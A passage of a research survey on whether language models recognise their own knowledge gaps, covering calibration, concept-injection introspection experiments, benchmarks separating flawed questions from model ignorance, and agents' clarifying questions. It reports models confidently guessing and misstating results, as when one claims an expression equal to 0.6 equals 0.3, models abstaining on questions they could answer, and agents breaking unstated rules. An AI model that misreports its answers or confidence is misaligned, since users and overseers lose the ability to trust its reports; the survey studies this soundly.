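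If models fall back on a word's usual meaning, they should often repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, and they did. DeepSeek's first answer was wrong on 229 of 761 questions, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. A majority vote left 65% of its errors on redefined words uncorrected, compared with 43% of its errors on words with their usual meaning.

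Asking the model what the term means doesn't help much either. When DeepSeek explained each term from its own knowledge and then answered with that explanation in the prompt, its accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%. The explanations fixed 86 errors and caused 79 new ones. The actual definitions raised accuracy to 97%.

Supplying a definition also made confidence more informative in a test of Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a confidence score with its answers. When the researchers added a short explanation drafted from the source, the AUROC of Jev's confidence rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the synthetic questions and from 0.636 to 0.868 on contracts. The contract figures need more caution because two models that checked a sample of 20 contract questions both supported the answer key on only 13.

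This doesn't show that the definition taught Jev to judge itself better. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, and the remaining errors may have been easier to recognise. The result is still a problem for an overseer, because confidence gave the least warning while the definition was missing, when a warning would have been most useful.

The researchers could predict the errors with outside information. They ranked the synthetic questions by DeepSeek's likelihood of error, with an AUROC of 0.85, using the answer key and the probabilities that a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave to the answer options. Without the key, the small model's uncertainty predicted errors on redefined words only slightly better than chance.

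A model could still list the missing definition as a gap by reasoning about the document. Contracts usually define their capitalised terms, so a model could flag "Trademarks" without doubting its answer. It would be using its knowledge of contracts, and a model that had not attempted the question could do this just as well.

### Recall feels the same whether or not it is right

A probe might find signs of error in a model's activations that don't appear in its stated confidence. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this works for only some errors. They distinguish unassociated errors, which have no basis in what the model learned, from associated errors, which rest on a misleading association. Inventing a birthplace for someone who barely appears in the training data is an unassociated error. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia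 is an associated error, because Sydney and Australia often occur together in text.

The argument is that correct recall also relies on strong associations. The model retrieves "Paris" as the capital of France through the same sort of process that might lead it to give "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and nothing in that process checks whether the answer is correct. If so, activations should show whether the model is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true.

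To test this, Cheang and colleagues compared the computations and activations behind both kinds of error with those behind correct answers. Unassociated errors formed distinct clusters, so they could be detected reliably. The activations for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on these errors.

The result fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude's default reply that it has too little information. In both cases the model's computation distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar material, and familiarity is a good guide to truth only when familiar material is mostly right. The trivia scores may have been high because this is often true of questions about well-known facts. Yax and colleagues found a related limit when they trained models to predict their own accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, the models'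 confidence tracked the consistency of their answers rather than their accuracy.

An overlap in activations doesn't rule out a difference, and a more sensitive probe might find one. But a difference can improve a gap list only if the model uses it when writing the list. The tax case is probably a hard one, since the model's internal state may be similar whether it recalls the outdated donation rule or any other rule.

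### Disclaiming knowledge that the model has

Models can also report gaps that aren't there. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Nie (2026) tested GPT-5 on a benchmark of 2,226 dated US facts, such as stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right, compared with the roughly 27% expected from guessing.

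If these percentages all cover the same facts, nearly everything GPT-5 claimed to know was right, and nearly all of its wrong answers were among the 62% of facts it said it didn't know. A list of those facts would have almost perfect recall as a list of its errors, but only 39% precision. Even allowing for lucky guesses, GPT-5 seems to have known nearly half of those facts.

When Nie also told models to answer as of a past date, they dropped most of their claims to prior knowledge, but their accuracy didn't change. Their claims therefore depended partly on the role the prompt gave them. In some cases models overclaimed, reporting knowledge for up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

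### Setting limits and then ignoring them

General descriptions of a model's abilities raise a further problem, since the model has no particular answer to judge. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models from 2024 each write tasks it considered feasible and tasks it considered infeasible, with a reason such as missing context or insufficient expertise. The researchers then gave each model 400 of its own tasks of each kind, and the model could attempt a task or decline it with a reason.

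A model counted as consistent if it attempted a task it had called feasible, or if it declined a task it had called infeasible and gave the same reason both times. The best overall score was 80%, while a model that attempted everything would have scored 50%. For limits of ability, all five models leaned towards calling a task feasible and later declining it.

Missing or incoherent context was among the weakest areas. GPT-4o later declined only 36% of the tasks it had written to be infeasible for this reason and correctly identified the reason. The figure was 17% for Mistral Large and 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kale and Nadadur suggest that models fill in missing context from their training when they attempt a task. In three of the five models, the most common confusion was between missing context and limited ability. A gap list with the same confusion could lead a user to look for a stronger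 model when the original one only needed an attachment.

The scores measure only consistency, so a model that attempts a task it called feasible and fails still counts as consistent. A model could also be bad at inventing infeasible tasks but quite good at recognising them.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models' predictions of their own success with their actual success. Every model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

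A year later, in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found the opposite bias, with recent models underestimating their general ability. In a quick experiment from December 2026, models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Models could identify whether they belonged to the ChatGPT or Claude family, but they couldn't identify their version without a system prompt that stated it.

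Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a model released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from training data about older models than from its own performance. This would explain the low estimates, because older models were weaker. It would also help explain why the self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected were almost unrelated to the models' measured behaviour.

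A model can be overconfident about a task while underestimating its general ability. These two studies also tested different models with different questions, so both findings can be true. An overconfident model would leave weaknesses that matter to the task off its list of gaps, while a model that describes its predecessors' abilities instead of its own would list weaknesses it no longer has.

### Concepts injected into activations

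All of this leaves open whether a model can report anything about its internal state. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by changing the state directly, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to digital neurosurgery. The experimenter finds a pattern of activation associated with a concept, such as the ocean, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes an unrelated prompt. The experimenter then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The experimenter chose the concept and so knows the right answer, which doesn't appear in the text.

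Claude models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept, which shows that a change in activations can produce a correct report about that change. But Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), also describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. Other groups have since studied detection in models with public weights, sometimes after training them for the task.

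Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect in Lindsey's experiment. Each injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. To separate these possibilities, they added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey used because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

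Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in another kind of experiment, where models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only basic features of the input did about as well as the models, so success on this task does not show that a model has access to its activations. When they derived the labels so that they were no longer connected to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

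Shiller (December 2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments in *LLM Introspection* and repeated several of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, and models tend to deny having mental states, which also complicates the measurements. Shiller concludes that these factors generally weaken the case for introspection, but that the most plausible candidates for it are models that only their developers can test fully. Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models are exceptions.

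The dispute over introspection matters less for gap lists than it might seem. Singh and colleagues say that to introspect, a model must represent its own states as such, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. They point out that a simple rule that printed a warning whenever activations exceeded some threshold could detect injections reliably without doing this. Such a rule would be good enough for an overseer if it responded to errors. Doubts about introspection also don't undermine the trivia result, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers, whatever produced that confidence.

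But an injection adds something unusual to the model's state, whereas a missing definition adds nothing. Even a model that detected every injected concept might miss the error about trademarks, because applying a word's ordinary meaning is not unusual. It might miss an associated error for the same reason.

Noticing a problem is also different from identifying it. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models can detect an injection without being able to name the injected concept. Confidence scores have a similar limitation. A low score on the woman's tax return would give her a reason to check it, but she would still have to find the donation rule herself.

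## Can models tell a flawed question from their own ignorance?

A warning that doesn't name the donation rule could still help the woman if it showed her where to look. If her question leaves out a fact (data uncertainty), the model should ask her for it. If the question is complete but the model can't answer it (model uncertainty), she needs a search engine or an accountant. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also pairs ambiguous inputs with clarifying questions and knowledge gaps with searches. If the model confuses the two, the woman might look for old pay slips and leave last year's donation rule in her return.

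Asking a model whether a question is flawed or the model just doesn't know the answer is the coarsest test of its stated reason for doubt, because it doesn't have to name the missing fact. An early paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested even less. It counted any expression of uncertainty, so a model could succeed while giving a wrong reason or none. The paper mixed 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 that three annotators agreed were unanswerable, and scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 75.5 and two human volunteers averaged 84.9.

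### Three permitted outputs

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, also test the reason. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has 3,505 questions in two groups. The knowledge group has 1,165 questions that normally require a web search or a database, neither of which the models had, and 1,032 unanswerable questions from Yin and colleagues. The reasoning group combines 674 olympiad maths problems with 634 standard maths problems that lack a necessary condition. For example, a problem might ask how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three sprints three times a week, without giving the length of a sprint.

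After reasoning step by step, a model must give one of three outputs: an answer, "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". "Data uncertain" is correct for a flawed question. "Model uncertain" is correct for a sound question that the model fails to answer correctly, so the questions that test this label differ from model to model.

Each label has its own F1 score. For "data uncertain", let *R* be the share of flawed questions that receive the label, and *f* the share of the model's failures on sound questions that receive it. Recall is *R*. Precision, adjusted for the different sizes of the two sets, is *R*/(*R* + *f*). Then

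F1(data) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *f*).

For "model uncertain", let *m* be the share of failures that receive the label, and *g* the share of flawed questions that wrongly receive it:

F1(model) = 2*m* / (1 + *m* + *g*).

A program that labelled everything "data uncertain" would have *R* = *f* = 1 and score 66.7 out of 100 for flawed questions. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate on the knowledge questions. It scored 72.0 there for flawed questions, only about five points more than this program, and 29.0 for its own limits. The formulas imply that it labelled between 17 and 24% of its failures "model uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on the reasoning questions, scoring 82.5 for flawed questions and 86.6 for its own limits. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

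Even the good scores may overstate models' ability to make this distinction. Many of the flawed knowledge questions concern taste, philosophy or the distant future, such as whether one would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea. A model can recognise these by their subject, without checking what it knows. Some, such as whether humans are alone in the universe, could not be settled by any clarification from the user. In the reasoning group, 582 of the 634 flawed problems come from a set of grade-school exercises, while all the sound ones are at olympiad level. A model could score well by calling easy-looking problems flawed and hard-looking ones too difficult.

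### Guessing or blaming the question

Ren and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, with and without "thinking", the long reasoning some models produce before answering. The table shows how thinking changed the F1 score for "model uncertain", along with accuracy on the sound reasoning problems.

| Qwen3 size | Own limits, knowledge | Own limits, reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning |
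|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.7 → 19.3 | 36.6 → 12.7 | 16.0% → 35.6% |
| 4B | 7.6 → 19.0 | 23.3 → 10.9 | 72.3% → 35.5% |
| 8B | 4.0 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 18.7 | 53.9% → 77.7% |
| 32B | 55.2 → 65.0 | 52.2 → 35.0 | 52.4% → 80.4% |
| 235B | 53.2 → 40.5 | 84.8 → 0.0 | 78.9% → 80.0% |

Thinking lowered the score on the reasoning questions at every model size. For the largest model, the score fell from 84.8 to 0.0, while accuracy rose slightly. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason come to treat questions as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question. But a model that treats questions as solvable should be less likely to call them flawed. Thinking also doesn't always lower the score. It raised the score on knowledge questions at three of the five sizes, and GPT-5 mini, which also thinks, had the highest score of all on the reasoning questions, 89.5.

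A score of 0.0 shows only that the largest model almost never used "model uncertain" on a problem it failed. It may have labeled those problems flawed, or it may have given wrong answers. Its F1 score for flawed questions, 68.1, is compatible with any value of *f* from 0 to 94%. The project's public repository, ren258's *UA-Bench Evaluation Code*, lists code and questions but no model outputs that could show which it did.

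The paper does break down two other models' responses to GAIA, which supplies 165 of the searchable questions. Every GAIA question has an answer, so "data uncertain" is always the wrong label. Qwen3-4B without thinking answered 71.5% of them incorrectly and apparently labelled 13.9% "data uncertain". GPT-5 mini rarely guessed. It labelled 60.6% "model uncertain" and 30.3% "data uncertain", so it gave the wrong reason for a third of its abstentions.

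GPT-5 mini's responses also show a weakness in the score. The model got 21.2% of the GAIA questions right when it had to answer, but attempted only about 9% when the labels were available. It must have abstained on some questions it could have answered, and UA-Bench counts "model uncertain" as correct on those too.

The evidence suggests that when the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, can't solve a problem, it guesses more often than it calls the problem flawed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites results from AbstentionBench, 20 datasets that test whether models decline questions that nobody could answer as posed. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models. If such training taught models to blame the question, abstention should have increased. If thinking didn't help Qwen3-235B catch more flawed problems either, its scores imply that it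 called at most a third of the problems it failed flawed and gave wrong answers to the rest.

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, found the same tendency with puzzles that require combining up to eight given numbers to reach a target. Five models, including Qwen3-235B, almost never admitted they could not solve a puzzle when the prompt did not encourage them to. One model, asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, wrote an expression equal to 0.6 and claimed it equalled 0.3. The test gave the models no label for a flawed puzzle, so it shows how readily they guess but not what they would have blamed for a failure.

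Models sometimes mistake their own ignorance for a flaw in the question, or the reverse. One UA-Bench question asks which joke phrase disappeared from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. Models that couldn't look this up frequently called the question vague or unverifiable. Another problem compares how fast two people make chocolates but never gives either person's rate. Models often introduced symbols for the missing rates, then blamed their own inability to work out the rates for not solving the problem.

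### Training a model to use both labels

Ren and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 mini rewrote some maths problems to remove a condition and others to make them far too hard to solve without tools. Another model checked that the hard versions still had a unique answer and that the incomplete ones didn't. Of the 5,000 training problems, 2,852 were ordinary, 554 were incomplete and 1,594 were too hard.

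A correct answer or label scored +1, "Model uncertain" on an ordinary problem scored 0, and any other output scored −1. If the model's chance of solving an ordinary problem is *p*, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher on average whenever *p* is below one half.

| Model and training | Own limits, knowledge | Own limits, reasoning | Flawed questions, reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning |
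|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 7.6 | 23.3 | 68.6 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary problems only | 1.7 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, all three kinds | 20.7 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, before | 35.6 | 18.7 | 47.4 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, all three kinds | 54.1 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 77.9% |

The training helped both models without reducing their accuracy. By the formulas, Qwen3-4B labelled 13 to 20% of its failures on the reasoning problems "model uncertain" before training and 37 to 54% afterwards. Some of this increase may come from a learned shortcut, because the instructions for writing the hard problems recommended very large ranges and high numerical precision, features a model could recognise immediately. But the scores also rose on knowledge questions, which lack these features and were not part of the training.

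The run on ordinary problems may also help explain why thinking models score badly, since developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to solvable problems. Qwen3-4B caught at least 52% of the flawed reasoning problems before this run and at most 23% afterwards. It had evidently learned to answer the flawed problems, which is more evidence that such training encourages guessing.

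Other training methods don't separate the two labels. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a single "I don't know", so its model gives the same reply to an unanswerable question as to a maths problem that is too hard for it. More detailed reasons can also be unreliable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained with various penalties for wrong answers. In 59% the model wrote something like "this is taking too long", and in 23% that the problem was too hard. Models trained with low penalties mostly cited time, while those trained with a high penalty more often cited difficulty. The models may have abstained on different problems, but the penalty seems to have affected the stated reason as well as the decision to abstain.

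### When a model must choose a remedy

ConfuseBench leaves less room for guessing because a model has to choose between asking the user, searching for documents and working through the problem step by step, and each choice implies a different cause of its difficulty. Llama-3-70B called nearly every question in the benchmark ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues established most of the causes with the kind of intervention test described earlier. They gave a model a question and all the documents needed to answer it. If the model failed, they recorded limited ability as the cause. If it succeeded, they removed some of the documents and added newly retrieved ones. If it then failed, they recorded missing documents as the cause. For ambiguity, they mostly rewrote clear questions to be vague and kept those that the model got wrong until it received a clarification.

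The table shows how often three of the tested models, all from 2024 or earlier, recognised each cause.

| Model | Missing documents | Ambiguous question | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 85% | 14% |

The best of the six models, Qwen2.5-72B, identified 55% of the causes, whereas always answering "ambiguous" would identify 38%. So when these models had to choose a cause, they tended to attribute the problem to the question. An irrelevant document could prompt this. For example, given a request for the best yoga class in New York and a document about classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

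Incorrect labels may explain part of the mismatch. Liu and colleagues excluded any question that the tested model could already answer, but a weak model might fail a "missing documents" question even after receiving the documents. The model would then be correct to cite limited ability, but the benchmark would mark that diagnosis as wrong.

Models were better at identifying the cause of their confusion when they first wrote a question about what confused them. If the answer to that question is a fact, the model can search for it. If several answers would be reasonable, as with "Which city are you referring to?", only the user can choose between them. If the model just repeats the original question, it probably hasn't understood it. To help tell facts from choices, the researchers gave the model a made-up answer and asked for a different one, which is easy for a city but hard for a fact the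 model doesn't know. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49 to 61%, and Llama-3-70B's from 41 to 55%. A specific item on a gap list may therefore reveal more about the cause than the model's own label for it.

### Settling on one reading

A model can't report an ambiguity it doesn't notice, and its confidence may not reveal the problem either. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 factual questions in three versions. One has a single answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. Their instructions give an example of the third kind: "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" Five models, none trained for long reasoning, asked for clarification on 0 to 3.5% of the incomplete questions. The prompt required a one-sentence answer with no extra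 text, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would ask without that restriction.

A model that settles on one region can give the same answer every time with high probability. Gemma 3 12B's measured uncertainty was lower for answers to the incomplete questions than for wrong answers to complete ones. Across the five models, all 16 uncertainty measures became worse at identifying bad responses when the researchers mixed incomplete questions with complete ones.

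Questions with several good answers cause the opposite error. If a model divides its probability equally among *N* correct answers, each gets 1/*N*, and a standard measure of uncertainty gives −log(1/*N*) = log *N*. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War would therefore look uncertain when asked to name one.

Ambiguity can also raise uncertainty if the model spreads its answers over several readings of a question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, are acceptable answers. A system that predicted errors from the spread of the model's answers put the chance of error at 73.8%, although the model's answer was acceptable. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity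 lowered the prediction to nearly zero.

The size of an uncertainty score doesn't show whether the question is flawed or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. For Llama 3.1 8B, six such scores separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions in one dataset barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. Classifiers trained on the model's activations reached 0.71 and 0.73, so the activations carried more information about ambiguity than the scores did. On ordinary trivia questions, however, the classifiers did no better than the scores.

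The wording of the answers doesn't make up for this. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the person or thing the question was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers told the models to give accurate, concise answers and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level.

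The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and attempted the other 471. Only 27 of those attempts (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that context was missing, though this count came from a search for set phrases and may have missed unusual wordings. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. But the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

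Sadi and colleagues at first undercounted how often the models responded well to incomplete questions. Their two raters agreed closely with each other, but both had marked many replies as wrong answers when they only asked for the missing information. A later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them in response to incomplete questions.

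## Do models ask for the information that is missing?

Clarifying questions have to name the missing item, unlike labels such as "data uncertain", so they give the best-controlled evidence about gap lists. An experimenter removes a known item from a complete task and checks whether the model asks for it. Recall is the share of removed items that the model asks for, and precision is the share of its questions that are about a removed item.

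The method covers only absent facts, not false beliefs or learned shortcuts, so a model could ask excellent questions and still write poor gap lists. A model's failures to ask are stronger evidence about its gap lists than its successes, because an absent fact is probably one of the easier gaps to notice.

### One missing value

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) reduces the task to its simplest form. It describes a problem by its variables, their possible values, the constraints relating the variables, the values already given, and a target to solve for. A problem is underspecified if the target doesn't follow from the rest. In QuestBench, one more value is always enough to solve an underspecified problem, and the model picks its question from a list of options.

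One of their examples reads: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? In symbols,

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1.

We can find the right question by working backwards from the target, *y*, which depends on *x*₀ and *x*₁. The problem gives *x*₁, so the model should ask for *x*₀, the number of eggs Janet had at first. If the problem also said that Janet bought some flour, the amount of flour would be unknown too, but no constraint would connect it to *y*, so asking about it would be a miss. The flour might be a plausible item on a gap list, but only the number of eggs would be a faithful one.

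QuestBench has four sets of problems. The table gives the best score that any tested model reached on each.

| Set | What the model must ask about | Options, on average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | A property of an imaginary person, given rules about her | 38 | 49.9% |
| Planning-Q | The starting position of a block, to find the shortest plan for moving blocks | 46 | 47.3% |
| GSM-Q | A value in a school maths problem written in words | 3.5 | 94.1% |
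| GSME-Q | A value in a school maths problem written as equations | 3.5 | 99.3% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are out of date. They had already nearly solved the school problems, though they had only a few options to choose from on each. The logic and planning problems offered dozens of options and needed longer searches. A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep got 99.8% of the logic questions and 93.9% of the planning questions right.

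To test whether the models chose the wrong questions just because they couldn't do the logic or the planning, Li and colleagues restored the missing values and had the models solve the complete problems. They then rescored the questions, keeping only problems the model had solved in at least one complete version. In planning, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question for 53.8% of the problems it could solve, compared with 47.3% of all problems. So it could often solve a problem without being able to identify what was missing from the incomplete version.

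In logic, this restriction barely changed the scores, but it also removed hardly any problems. All 1,150 remained for GPT-4o, and 1,101 remained for Gemma 2 2B, a small model that chose the right question 0.1% of the time. The complete logic problems have true-or-false answers, and many have several complete versions, so a model could meet the restriction by guessing. The planning result is better evidence that solving a problem and identifying its missing information are different abilities.

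A model can also recognize that information is missing but misidentify what it is. In another test, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models answer "not sure". Success at telling the two kinds apart correlated only weakly with success at choosing the right question, at 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the school problems.

### Agents that rarely ask

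A list of options shows a model what could be missing. Agents at work don't have such a list, and nobody tells them when to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in a log of 3,051 past events, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. A simulated user answers questions but doesn't volunteer anything.

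In this benchmark, some details are known only to the user. Recall is the share of these details that the agent asked for, and precision is the share of its requests that covered a new one. Precision falls when the agent asks about something in the log, something irrelevant or the same thing twice.

Among seven agents, recall ranged from 10.6% for the one running Gemini 3.7 Flash to 44.3% for the one running Claude Opus 5. Precision ranged from 60 to 77%. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew, but agents contacted the user only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. Their questions were nearly always specific and answerable.

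The researchers then added a step before the work began. The agent had to look through the task and the log, identify the details it couldn't settle, and write a question about each. It could also return an empty list. This step is close to asking the agent to list its own knowledge gaps.

| Agent's model | Recall | Precision | Contacts with the user per task | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
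| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% → 85.0% | 60.4% → 42.5% | 0.24 → 1.37 | 39.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% → 69.0% | 70.6% → 60.9% | 0.21 → 0.84 | 26.2% → 35.4% |

With the extra step, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for most of the missing details, so its failure to ask in the ordinary runs wasn't due to an inability to name them. But more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. Someone who asks this agent to list missing details before it starts will get a much more complete list than its ordinary behaviour would suggest, but will have to ignore much of it.

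More background information doesn't have the same effect. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B more of the user's history, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but its recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history. A long history may make a guess look better supported than it is.

### Questions about things the user already said

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents ask when different people want the same task done. A model played 44 users, including experts, retirees and students, and rewrote 74 web tasks in their words. The rewrites sometimes left out a requirement or added a new one. The agents saw only the conversation, not the original task.

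Nine agents asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Agents that asked more questions didn't necessarily ask more about omitted requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, of which about 24 (15%) concerned an omitted requirement, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65, of which about 27 (42%) did.

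The 24% isn't quite a measure of precision, because a question about a stated requirement can be reasonable. For example, agents often asked for confirmation when some users wanted a review before the agent sent an email or made a booking. The count also depends on a model's judgement of what the user had stated. Two human annotators agreed with that judgement only modestly beyond chance, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.20.

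The researchers also reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. This looks like the opposite of the iPrefBench result, where asking first raised both agents' success.

Two differences between the benchmarks may explain this. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. The same agent succeeded when it was given the original instruction and didn't ask. The simulated user in iPrefBench was more reliable, and 96.6% of its replies were both grounded and limited to the question.

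The other difference is that missing information caused only a minority of the failures in PersonaCUABench. Of the runs that scored lower than the same agent's run on the original request, only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. Neither asking a question nor listing only missing information can do much about those errors.

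### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gaps in *AM-BENCH*. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint (such as a rule against opening confidential files) was either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, in 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task and kept to all its constraints, including any the prompt had left out.

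Nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have achieved. If a run contained a question, they replaced its outcome with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*,

where *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the success rate on the complete version.

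| What the task lacks | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A clear constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
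| A stated constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing and least when a constraint was missing. Without the constraint, agents completed the task as often as with full instructions but broke the unstated rule in over 95% of runs. They also hardly ever asked. Since no run succeeded, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of runs, assuming the matching complete tasks were of average difficulty.

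The estimates are biased upward because the formula assumes that the answer to every question supplies everything missing. An agent that asked about the wrong thing gets the same credit as one that asked about the removed item. The gain of 24 points for a missing goal is therefore probably too high, and the small gain for a missing constraint may be too.

An agent struggles to continue without a goal, but it can finish a task without noticing that it lacks a rule. The phone agents behaved similarly. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the option a user normally preferred was unavailable. But when an agent had to book a trip without knowing the dates, it accepted the dates the app had already filled in and never treated them as an open choice. The error in the woman's tax return is of this second kind, because the model had a donation rule to apply and so nothing interrupted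 the calculation.

The way information is removed can also matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made complete tasks incomplete by either deleting details or replacing them with vague phrases such as "the file". They report that vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deletions may be easier to notice. Tests that only delete details could therefore overstate how well agents notice gaps in ordinary, loosely worded requests.

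### How much a question is worth

Recall and precision treat all missing items as equally important. LHAW also measures gain per question, the improvement in success divided by the number of questions asked. On one set of 100 incomplete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% without a user to ask and 71% with one, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It asked 186 questions, so it gained 32/186 = 0.17 percentage points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked about two and a half times as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question.

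A model can have a high gain per question and still have low recall. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, but it asked questions in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and went from 69% to 91%. These models are now about a year old, but gain per question would have the same weakness with newer ones.

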